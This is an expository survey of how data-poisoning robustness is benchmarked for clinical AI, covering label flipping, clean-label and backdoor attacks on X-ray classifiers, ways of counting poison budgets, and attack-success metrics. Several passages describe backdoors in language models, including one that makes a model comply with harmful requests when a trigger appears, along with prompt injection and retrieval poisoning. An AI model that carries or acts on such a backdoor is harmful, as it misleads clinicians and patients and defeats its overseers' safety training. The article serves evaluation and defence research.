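# Benchmarks for data-poisoning robustness in clinical AI

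## What data poisoning is and what a test of it must contain

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model errs in a way the attacker wants. Clinical models learn from past cases that each come with an answer, called the label, such as the radiologist's finding for a chest X-ray, the diagnosis for a tissue slide, or the outcome for a patient record. Someone who can add or change cases in the training data can influence what the model later reports about new patients. A poisoning benchmark is a fixed, repeatable test of how much harm poisoning does and how much of that harm a defence prevents.

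Data poisoning predates most clinical AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that wrote detection rules for computer worms. Two years later, researchers showed that a filter trained on spam containing many words from legitimate mail would block legitimate mail too. The attack didn't require breaking into the filter, and someone attacking a hospital model likewise often needs only a way into the training data.

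### Poisoning and its neighbours

Ordinary label error and poisoning are easy to confuse because both can leave wrong answers in the training data. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) introduces LNMBench, which measures how well training methods handle ordinary label error. The paper compares 10 methods on seven medical image datasets under three patterns of error: labels swapped at random, labels replaced with wrong answers that a trained model rated plausible for the image, and real annotation mistakes in collections such as CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays. The methods did substantially worse when errors were frequent or came from real annotation.

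The errors in LNMBench are not chosen to cause a particular harm. Random errors are spread across the whole dataset and partly cancel out, whereas an attacker can put every wrong label on the early pneumonia cases from one clinic. Tolerance of random error is therefore weak evidence of resistance to poisoning. The same caution applies to the benchmark suite in *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias et al., 2026), which covers models that outline structures in images.

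Vassilev and colleagues use "evasion" for attacks that alter an input at the time of use and leave the model unchanged. If an attacker alters one scan before it reaches the model, the model still processes the next patient's scan as usual. The counterpart for language models is prompt injection, in which text that reaches the model contains instructions meant to steer it away from its task. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) presents a clinical benchmark for prompt injection, with some injections entered directly and others planted in documents that the model retrieves.

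Corrupting those documents can do damage through false medical information alone, without any hidden instructions. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 67% of true-or-false questions about one chest X-ray collection without reference material, 90% with clean material and 78% after one of the attacks. Removing the false material from the library undoes the harm because the model's parameters never changed. If the training data is poisoned, the error is in the parameters, and cleaning the data does nothing until developers retrain the model. The literature calls both "poisoning". For instance, *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) includes a "poisoning benchmark" that corrupts passages and chains of reasoning supplied to a model, but not its training data.

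### What attackers aim for and how they tamper

The attacker's aim determines which measurement will show the damage. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes an aim by the cases the attacker wants the model to get wrong and the cases on which its performance should not change. Errors on the intended cases are target damage, and errors anywhere else are collateral damage.

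An attack meant to degrade the model's overall performance targets every case. It requires poisoning a relatively large share of the training data, such as 10% or 20%, and Vassilev and colleagues note that routine monitoring of accuracy and similar metrics usually reveals it. At the other extreme, the attacker targets a single case, such as one patient's scan. The model performs normally on everyone else, so testing it on thousands of other patients may not reveal the attack.

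An attack on one patient group falls between these extremes. Jagielski and colleagues proposed this kind of attack and tested it outside medicine, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small everyday photographs. With 126 poisoned images, they produced a 74% error rate on one subgroup, while accuracy on the rest stayed close to that of a model trained on clean data. In a hospital, an attacker might flip labels only for women under 40, and would not need to alter any patient's image once the model is in use.

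In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds training cases that carry a chosen pattern, the trigger, and must later put the same pattern on any input they want the model to misread. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) ran an early clinical test of this attack on a model that classifies several diseases in chest X-rays. A three-by-three-pixel square was enough to serve as the trigger. A backdoored model can pass every ordinary test on X-rays without the trigger.

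The tampering takes two main forms. Label flipping changes the recorded answer, for example from "pneumonia" to "no finding", and can leave the image as it was. It takes little skill, but Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that a high share of wrong labels may arouse suspicion, and a radiologist who re-reads a sample of cases has some chance of noticing. A clean-label attack alters the image slightly and leaves the correct label in place, so checking the labels won't reveal it. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) explain one common version in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, in which the altered image still looks like the original, but the model's internal representation of it has moved towards that of another case.

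Researchers do not always measure whether a poisoning attack achieved its aim. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 clean-label poisons on PathMNIST, a set of small tissue images, and gives the result as test accuracy before and after poisoning. The method it follows was designed to make a model misclassify one chosen image, and overall accuracy is a poor gauge of whether that happened.

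### One chest X-ray classifier, from archive to ward

A classifier that sorts chest X-rays into pneumonia and no finding might use images from hospital archives, where technicians, analysts and research coordinators handle them as part of their jobs. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) treats this routine access as the main threat. The paper's scenarios are hypothetical. In one, an insider uses access to the image archive to make a pneumonia model miss disease in particular demographic groups.

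Anyone who records the findings, or maintains the software that turns written reports into labels, can also flip the labels. If several hospitals contribute, an attacker at any of them can poison the training data, even in federated learning, where hospitals keep their records and send a central server only their updates to the model's parameters. A hostile hospital can also corrupt its update directly, without falsifying any patient records, which Vassilev and colleagues class separately as model poisoning.

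Developers often take a model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of local images. The original model may already be poisoned, and so may a model that an outside company trains for the hospital. Cinà and colleagues observe that a dishonest supplier has to keep the model's accuracy high to get it past the buyer's checks. Once the classifier is in use, an attacker with a backdoor still has to get the trigger onto an X-ray. Each retraining draws new cases from the archive, and Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning of a pneumonia model could go unnoticed for six to 12 months because its effects blend with those of retraining.

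### Counting the errors

Testers measure an attack's effect on this classifier by counting its correct and incorrect answers. The figures below are invented and describe 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia, so the prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition) is 10%. The clean reference model is the same model trained the same way on uncorrupted data.

| | Clean reference model | Poisoned model |
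|---|---:|---:|
| Pneumonia, flagged (true positives) | 90 | 70 |
| Pneumonia, missed (false negatives) | 10 | 30 |
| No pneumonia, flagged (false positives) | 90 | 90 |
| No pneumonia, cleared (true negatives) | 810 | 810 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% |

The four counts for each model form its confusion matrix. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 70 of 100 after poisoning. The false negative rate is the share it misses, so the two add up to one. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model correctly clears. Accuracy mixes sensitivity and specificity in proportions that depend on prevalence:

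accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

The poisoned model's accuracy is 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.88. It misses 20 more patients with pneumonia than the clean reference model, and its accuracy is two points lower. If half the patients had pneumonia, the same loss of sensitivity would lower accuracy by ten points.

Most classifiers give each patient a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a score counts as pneumonia. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The example contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and AUROC is the share that the model ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. Random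 guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC does not depend on the threshold, which is a drawback in a poisoning test. If an attack lowers every patient's score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a hospital that keeps its old threshold will miss more patients. The meaning of a high AUROC also depends on which answer the tester treats as correct. Nwadike and colleagues report an AUROC of up to 1.00 on X-rays carrying their trigger, which measures the attacker's success.

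### The parts of a benchmark

A poisoning benchmark must specify the task, the attacker's knowledge and budget, the training procedure, a clean reference model, an untouched test set and the metrics. If it leaves any of these open, two teams can report different damage from what looks like the same attack.

The task comprises a dataset, a question put to the model and the errors that count as harm. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the system including its training data, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about it. Many studies assume an attacker between these extremes. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, the attacker cannot see the training data or the model's parameters and can only add cases, but has a separate sample of similar data and enough computing power to train a comparable model. An adaptive attacker also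 knows the defence and designs the attack to evade it. The budget is the amount of data the attacker may corrupt, stated as a share of the training set (the poison rate) or as a number of items (the poison count).

Whether a poisoning attack works can depend on how the model is trained. Cinà and colleagues describe a clean-label method that succeeds when developers fine-tune a third-party model without changing the part that extracts image features. The attack fails if they retrain that part too. The same poisoned X-rays could therefore compromise one hospital's model but not another's if the two were trained differently.

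Choosing the right clean comparison takes care, as *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) shows in a study of federated learning where one or two hospitals attack the shared model. In its skin-lesion dataset, one centre holds 53.4% of the training images. When that centre attacks, the shared model gets worse partly because it loses the centre's honest images. Malkani therefore also trained models with the centre absent and no attack, and kept the batches of images at the other centres identical in nearly all runs. When the server combined the centres' updates by taking their median, the missing data lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the sensitivities for each lesion type) by 7.5 points, and the attack lowered it by another 3.8. If Malkani had compared only with the ordinary clean model, the attack would have appeared to cause the whole 11-point drop. The 3.8 is an average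 over several attacks, of which only label flipping corrupts data; the others tamper with the updates.

The test set has to be one the attacker can't alter. Developers commonly split one collection into a training part and a test part, so a corrupted archive can corrupt both. If a diseased case in the test part has been relabeled as healthy, a model that misses the disease is scored as correct. Accidental overlap between the two parts is also a problem. Malkani found 49 pairs of identical images in the skin-lesion data, 17 of them with one copy on each side of the split, though removing those 17 test images changed the clean results by less than 0.16 points. A backdoor test also needs a second version of the test set with the trigger added.

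A benchmark should measure clinical reliability, meaning dependable performance across the conditions and patients the model will be used on. A single average cannot establish this, so the benchmark should report results for each condition and patient group, along with how often the attack succeeds. For language models, general exam scores cannot establish reliability either. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned data scored about as well on medical question sets as versions fine-tuned on clean data.

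### No shared benchmark yet found

A search of preprints, PubMed and the open web for work from 2025 and 2026 found no shared benchmark that covers all of this for clinical models trained on poisoned data. The nearest is Malkani's byzantine-fl-bench, whose code is public. It uses three multi-hospital datasets, on heart disease, breast cancer survival and skin lesions. It includes label flipping, clean comparison models and a score for the worst-served hospital, but it has no backdoor attacks and does not break results down by patient subgroup. All its models are linear, including the skin lesion model, which is a linear layer on top of fixed image features. The results may therefore not carry over to a deep network that a hospital retrains in full.

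Backdoor studies fill part of the gap, but each uses its own set-up. *BAPLe++* (2026) tests four medical foundation models (large models that others adapt to particular tasks) on six datasets of chest X-rays and tissue slides, and reports accuracy on clean images and under the backdoor attack. Its results cannot be compared with Malkani's because the models, attacks and measures all differ. There is also little outside pressure to agree on a common test, since clinical validation and regulatory pathways rarely require testing against attackers, as Abtahi and colleagues note.

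## How the amount of corruption is counted

Poisoning studies usually state how much data the attacker can corrupt as a percentage, such as "1% poisoned". This can mean 1% of all the training data, of the cases with one diagnosis, or of the cases with that diagnosis in a single patient group.

Suppose a hospital archive holds 100,000 chest X-rays, and 10,000 of them show pneumonia. Women under 40 account for 4,000 of the X-rays, and 200 of theirs show pneumonia. An attacker flips half of those 200 labels to "no finding". (The figures are invented.)

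| Base of the percentage | X-rays | 1% of the base | The 100 flipped labels as a share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole archive | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| All pneumonia cases | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| All women under 40 | 4,000 | 40 | 2.5% |
| Women under 40 with pneumonia | 200 | 2 | 50% |

All four percentages in the last column describe the same attack. Conversely, "1% poisoned" could mean anything from 1,000 X-rays to two. The share of the whole archive is a product of three numbers:

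share of all data = share of the group's positive cases flipped × prevalence in the group × group's share of the data

In this example, the overall share is 0.50 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.001, or 0.1%. For a rare condition in a small group, the last two factors keep the overall share tiny however many of the group's labels the attacker flips. Flipping all 200 would still corrupt only 0.2% of the archive. The other 9,800 pneumonia cases keep their correct labels, so the harm from the 100 flips depends on how differently the model treats young women and other patients, which the overall share does not measure.

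Papers calculate the poison rate from different totals. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) redefines the rate for clean-label attacks as a share of the class the attacker wants the model to output. It sets that rate at 50% for two attacks, because at 10% they succeeded only 48% and 2% of the time. In a dataset with ten equal classes, half of one class is 5% of the data. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026), on speech classifiers, defines the rate relative to the number of test samples, then drops the rate and reports the number of poisoned samples instead.

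Clinical datasets are often imbalanced, which makes the poisoned share of the whole dataset even less informative. *RPP* (2026) reports that a backdoor can reach a success rate above 95% with a poison rate of 0.3% in extremely imbalanced datasets. If 1% of cases have a condition, 0.3% of the dataset is as many cases as 30% of those with the condition.

### The argument for counting items

Some researchers would set percentages aside and count corrupted items. Their argument has four premises:

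1. An attacker pays for poisoning item by item. Altering 250 X-rays takes about the same work in a small archive as in a large one.
2. A model learns a false association from repeated exposure, and the number of exposures depends on the count. Abtahi and colleagues calculate that 250 items give 750 to 1,250 exposures over three to five passes through the data.
3. Extra clean data does not undo the lesson.
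4. Larger models, which usually train on more data, need no more examples than smaller ones to learn the same thing.

If all four hold, the number of items an attacker needs stays roughly constant as the dataset grows, so the share they need shrinks towards zero and a bigger dataset gives no protection. A benchmark with a fixed 1% budget would also test very different attackers depending on the size of the archive, since 1% is 100 images in an archive of 10,000 and 10,000 images in an archive of a million. Abtahi and colleagues call percentage budgets fundamentally flawed, citing work by Schwarzschild and colleagues that includes a fixed-percentage experiment.

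The main evidence comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on between 6 and 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained three models for each of 24 combinations of model size, amount of training data and number of poisoned documents.

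The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers tracked the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both, although the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model.

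Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, with a backdoor that made it comply when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In a similar experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the trigger made the model answer in German, success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes. For the Llama runs they fitted the formula

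success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. On this curve, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only three or four to the β needed for any given success rate. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same runs.

### How far the result carries

The experiments by Souly and colleagues suit the argument well because clean text does not contain the trigger phrase. Every training document with the trigger was therefore poisoned, however much clean text they added. In the Llama runs, the researchers similarly matched each poisoned request with one harmful request without the trigger, which the model was to refuse, so half of the harmful requests were poisoned in every run. The clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless requests. As a result, the poisoned share of the whole dataset varied enormously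 while the share within the relevant group stayed the same.

Label flipping in a patient group is different, because the group's correctly labelled cases contradict the flipped ones. If the archive in the table grows tenfold with correctly labelled data, the 100 flipped labels are among 2,000 pneumonia cases in women under 40, and the other 1,900 are correct. The count is unchanged, but the share within the group drops from 50% to 5%, so the flipped labels will probably do less damage.

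False medical beliefs raise the same difficulty, since a training set that contains a false claim about a drug will usually contain true ones too. The numbers also look different from those for backdoors. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents asserting false facts. The models typically adopted these facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though implausible facts required more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a belief rate of 8% with one document per false fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. There was no sharp threshold, and the last 400 documents raised the rate by only 4 percentage points.

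*Layer of Truth* (2025) varied the ratio of false text in further training and found that answers shifted steadily from correct to false as the ratio rose. This fits the view that the share of false text affects a model's beliefs, but a higher ratio usually also means more false text in total, so the result does not separate the effect of share from the effect of amount. Alber and colleagues (2025) reported that corrupting 0.001% of training tokens harmed medical language models, so a small overall share does not mean a model is safe.

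Even among backdoors, the number of poisoned examples needed varies. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, Souly and colleagues needed 20 at a high learning rate (the size of each update to the model) and 90 at a low one. They describe their attacks as "a narrow subset of backdoors" and found that later training on clean data could weaken the backdoors. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also found that whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, but theirs never took hold with fewer than 750, even where these made up almost half of the data.

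More clean data can also make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small handwritten-digit classifier with 500 poisoned images, all showing digits from 0 to 4 with a trigger and a wrong label. The trigger nearly always worked on those digits, but it caused the intended error on other digits only 9.8% of the time. When the researchers added 9,000 clean images of digits from 0 to 4, that rate rose to 60.5%. They argue that the poisoned images alone leave it unclear whether the wrong label goes with the trigger or with the kind of image, and that clean images of the same kind show that it goes with the trigger.

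They express this in a simplified formula for L, the fraction of the unwanted behaviour that the model picks up:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones on a scale from 0 to 1, and a and c are constants. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. In a language-model experiment with the same numbers of examples, the unwanted behaviour rose from 0% to 72%. The effect requires a trigger and closely related clean data, so it may not occur in many clinical attacks. Still, a poison count is hard to interpret without knowing the amount and kind of clean data.

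### Do 100 to 500 samples suffice in health care?

Abtahi and colleagues apply the argument to hospitals, stating that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI regardless of dataset size, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. They present this as an empirical finding, so its support depends on what the underlying studies tested.

The article cites five papers for the claim, none of which is a clinical study. Two are about general-purpose language models, two are about backdoors in general neural networks, and the fifth is the paper by Souly and colleagues. A table in the article groups the evidence by clinical use, such as "clinical documentation and diagnosis", but the study conditions it lists are mostly standard language datasets, general image collections and simulations. One row mentions "some medical imaging datasets" without naming them, and a footnote points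 to ten more references in a supplement. The row on vision transformers, a type of image model, cites a 2018 paper, which came out about two years before vision transformers appeared.

At least one of the numbers is also open to dispute. Abtahi and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Rando and Tramèr for the claim that attacks on models trained with human feedback succeed with less than 1% of the data poisoned. Clarke and colleagues summarise the same paper as finding that poisoning less than about 5% of the data does not produce a universal backdoor.

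Abtahi and colleagues suppose that 250 to 300 poisoned images among a million would be enough to make a pneumonia model miss disease in particular demographic groups. But if the attacker's "trigger" is membership of a group, many clean images contain it too. In an archive of a million X-rays with the same proportions as in the table above, 2,000 would show pneumonia in women under 40, and 250 flipped labels would affect 12.5% of them. We cannot tell from the experiments on gibberish and trigger phrases whether that is enough.

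The claim is a plausible hypothesis about trigger-based backdoors in clinical models. A direct test would add the same 250 poisoned X-rays to an archive of 10,000 images and to one of a million, then train the same model on each.

### Patients, annotators and hospitals

Corrupted items often share a source. One patient may have a dozen X-rays, one annotator may label thousands, and one hospital may supply a third of the data. A benchmark that scatters 100 wrong labels at random across an archive simulates an attacker with access to the whole archive, but a real attacker may control only one source.

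The percentage of corrupted data also depends on which dataset it is measured against. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of one hospital out of 50 contributing 20,000 samples, 250 of them poisoned. They describe the poisoned share of the pooled data, 0.025%, as invisible to statistical checks. But the same samples make up 1.25% of that hospital's data, so a check there would have a much better chance of detecting them. In another of their scenarios, someone with access to the feedback process for a clinical language model corrupts 100 to 200 examples out of 1,000 to 5,000, which is between 2% and 20% of the feedback.

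Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) counted corruption by hospital in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*. Four hospitals jointly trained a model that turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans for planning radiotherapy, and a server combined their updates by ordinary averaging. In each poisoning experiment, the researchers corrupted one hospital's training scans by blending in random noise at one of three strengths. They tested the model on patients from a fifth hospital that took no part in training. The table gives the average error in Hounsfield units, the CT brightness scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. The error without poisoning was 107.

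| Corrupted hospital | Patients in its dataset | 10% noise | 50% noise | 100% noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| B | 14 | 104 | 117 | 223 |
| A | 15 | 111 | 122 | 192 |
| C | 21 | 119 | 180 | 624 |
| D | 29 | 121 | 207 | 787 |

In every row, one hospital in four has corrupted data, yet at full noise the error ranges from 192 to 787. Corrupting the two largest hospitals' data did the most damage, which Raggio and colleagues attribute to their larger amounts of data. That explanation is tentative because there are only four hospitals, and they also differ in scanners and image settings. The columns show that the dose also depends on how strongly the attacker alters each item. At 10% noise, the errors were close to those of the clean model, although the number of corrupted patients was the same.

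All four hospitals were honest in the comparison run, so some of the added error may come from losing one hospital's good scans, an effect that Malkani's study separated out. Image error also does not show how many patients would have received a wrong radiation dose.

### What a benchmark should report

A benchmark should report the number of poisoned items, their share of all training data and of the target group, and the number of clean items in each. For the attack on the invented archive, it would report 100 flipped labels, which make up 0.1% of all X-rays and 50% of the pneumonia cases in women under 40. If the poisoned items come from a few patients, annotators or hospitals, the benchmark should also report how many.

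The count should cover only the corrupted items that reach the model. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) reports an "effective poisoning rate", the fraction of attempted poisoned records that pass an automatic chemistry check. Hospital archives may likewise reject duplicates and damaged files, so an attacker who submits 300 images may get only 200 into the training set.

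Testing a single amount of poison is rarely enough to characterise an attack. A dose-response curve plots the damage against the amount of poison, starting from zero, which is the clean reference model. The amounts tested have to cover the part where the curve rises. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in simple image classifiers succeeded more than 96% of the time at every rate tested, including 5%. The curve had already levelled off, so the results cannot show how little poison would have been enough.

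An attack's success can rise steeply with only a few more poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested a backdoor in a small add-on to a language model. The backdoor's success became statistically detectable at 15 poisoned examples (2.7% of the training data), reached about 50% at 19 (3.5%) and exceeded 90% at 23 (4.2%). A benchmark that tried only 10 and 30 examples would have found no effect at 10 and near-certain success at 30.

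*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) has a good design for such a curve. It starts from 6,000 medical questions with correct answers and replaces between 1% and 100% of the answers with subtly harmful ones. Each larger dose includes all the harmful answers from the smaller doses, so the curve is not distorted by a new choice of questions at each step. The paper repeats some doses with a different random seed to measure how much results vary between training runs. Because the total stays at 6,000, however, the number and share of harmful answers rise together. To separate their effects, a benchmark needs a second set of runs that keeps the poisoned items fixed and varies the amount of clean data.

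The measured effect of poisoning can depend as much on the outcome chosen as on the amount of corrupted data. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight language models on 1,000 false statements per fact about capital cities. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In a guessing game that depended on the same facts, they wrongly chose that capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true statements. For the pneumonia classifier, sensitivity among women under 40 should be plotted against the number of flipped labels in that group, with overall accuracy alongside it.

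## How attack success is measured

A drop in sensitivity can show how well an attack on a patient group worked, but it may not reveal a backdoor or an attack on one patient's scan. For these attacks, researchers report an attack success rate, but they use the term for two different quantities.

### One name for two measurements

To test a backdoor, researchers train a model on poisoned data, add the trigger to a set of test images and measure the share that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. This share, called the attack success rate, depends on which images are in the set. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, defines it over all test images with the trigger, including those that already belong to the attacker's class. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* excludes those images, as does Tamang (2026) in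 *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*.

The choice matters a great deal in medicine, where most patients in a dataset often don't have the condition. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia. If an attacker wants the answer "no pneumonia" and testers put a trigger on every X-ray, the clean reference model's answers don't change, because it never learned a backdoor. It clears 810 healthy patients and misses 10 sick ones, so 820 of the 1,000 X-rays get the answer the attacker wanted. The review's definition therefore gives an attack success rate of 82%, even though the model has no backdoor. Counting only the 100 patients with pneumonia gives 10%, the model's ordinary false negative rate.

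Even the narrower definition of attack success needs a control without poison, and Tamang's study includes one. It uses PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, with five training runs at each poison rate. Models trained without poison classified 2.9% of the pneumonia X-rays containing the trigger as normal. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the figure was 98.9%. Clean accuracy stayed close to 87% at poison rates of 1% and 5%. At 10% it averaged 76%, with a standard deviation of 16 points, so a single run could have made the attack look either well hidden or obvious.

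In an attack on a single case, which uses no trigger, researchers pick one test image, called the target, train a model on poisoned data and check whether the model gives the target the attacker's label. Each trial either succeeds or fails, so researchers have to repeat the experiment to get a success rate. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) drew ten random combinations of target and attacker's class, made one poisoned dataset for each and, in their CIFAR-10 tests, trained eight models on each dataset. They counted a success only when the model chose the attacker's class, so an attack failed if the attacker wanted "dog" and the model predicted "cat". A pneumonia classifier has only two possible answers, so any error on the target would count as a success.

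The success rate of a backdoor measures how widely a compromised model fails, while that of a single-case attack measures how reliably the attack produces a compromised model. If a backdoor has a 90% success rate, the model misreads 900 of 1,000 X-rays with the trigger, and the attacker can use the same backdoor on new patients for as long as the model is in service. If a single-case attack has the same rate, it worked in nine attempts out of ten, and each attempt needed its own poisoned dataset to harm one patient. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) tests both kinds of attack and distinguishes the figures by calling the single-case one "poison success".

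Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a success rate estimates an underlying probability, and that two rates can be compared only if those probabilities are comparable. They make this general argument using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model comply with harmful requests. They liken a bad comparison to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

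One study counted an attack as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, and compared it with an attack that had only one try. Poisoning tests could have the same flaw. If an attack works in 25% of training runs, and testers train eight models and count at least one success as a win, the success rate would be 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%.

### A shared protocol from 2021

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) provided the template for a standardized test in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*. They found that researchers had tested attacks on different models and targets, with different limits on how far an attacker could alter an image. Some had reported that a new attack was better than an old one without testing both under the same conditions.

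The benchmark protocol leaves researchers little freedom to choose their own test conditions. It uses a fixed random seed to select the target and the training images to be poisoned, so every attack is tested on the same images. An attack may change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The protocol tests attacks under two kinds of training. In transfer learning, the developer fine-tunes only the last layer of a network already trained on other, clean data. Training from scratch starts with random parameters and adjusts the whole network. In the CIFAR-10 version, the attacker may poison 25 of 2,500 images for transfer learning and 500 of 50,000 for training from scratch, which is 1% in both cases.

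The protocol also varies what the attacker knows. In the white-box transfer tests, the victim uses the same feature extractor that the attacker has. In the black-box tests, the victim uses one of two network designs that the attacker has not seen. Each result is an average of 100 trials, except for training from scratch on TinyImageNet, a larger photograph collection with 200 classes. The researchers ran only 25 trials there because training required too much computation.

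Each trial counts as one success or failure. For a backdoor attack, the testers put the trigger on a single target image, which puts both kinds of attack on the same scale. As a result, the benchmark doesn't measure how many other images with the trigger the same model would misclassify.

### What happened when conditions changed

Before setting up the benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the original tests of four attacks and then changed one condition at a time. Feature collision and convex polytope are single-case attacks that rely on the shift in internal representation described earlier, and the other two are backdoors. The table gives success rates in percent.

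| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original set-up | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Ordinary training | 51 | 19 | 1 | 11 |
| Common network design (ResNet-18) | 4 | 88* | 80 | 18 |
| Transfer learning from separate data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Design unknown to attacker | 4 | 16 | 86* | 2 |
| Target image mirrored | 7 | 40 | – | – |

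\* The original set-up already met this condition.

"Ordinary training" means randomly cropping and mirroring the training images and using stochastic gradient descent, the usual method at the time for adjusting an image model's parameters. The paper's main text gives the 19% figure for convex polytope, but a table in its appendix gives 12%. By either figure, the attack usually failed, although it had seemed almost certain to work.

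The limit on image changes also made a large difference. Under the 8-level limit, the success rate fell to 7% for feature collision and 10% for the clean-label backdoor. The original feature collision test had no fixed limit, and one of its poisoned images was a cat distorted beyond recognition. A person checking the training data could well have noticed it.

The last row of the table may be the most important for a hospital. These attacks target one exact image, and mirroring that image made feature collision fail 93% of the time. A patient's second X-ray is a new image, with a slightly different position and exposure. A test on a stored file therefore probably overstates the danger to the patient, but repeat scans would have to be tested to find out by how much.

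Under the standard protocol, the ranking of the attacks depended on the setting. With transfer learning and a known model, convex polytope had a higher success rate than feature collision on CIFAR-10 (33% against 22%) but a lower one on TinyImageNet (14% against 49%). Bullseye polytope, a newer attack, reached 85% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on TinyImageNet, but only 8.5% and 10.5% when the model was unknown. When the victim model was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, bullseye polytope's rate fell to 2%, and the attack from *Witches' Brew* had the highest rate at 26%. That figure averages 45%, 25% and 8% across three network designs.

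Schwarzschild and colleagues also kept the poison rate at 1% while increasing the size of the dataset a hundredfold. Abtahi and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence against percentage budgets. The table shows some of the success rates in percent, with each attack in its original set-up.

| Poisoned images / training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
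|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 / 500 | 46 | 100 | 6 | 26 |
| 50 / 5,000 | 63 | 88 | 10 | 50 |
| 200 / 20,000 | 76 | 76 | 4 | 56 |
| 500 / 50,000 | 78 | 26 | 92 | 53 |

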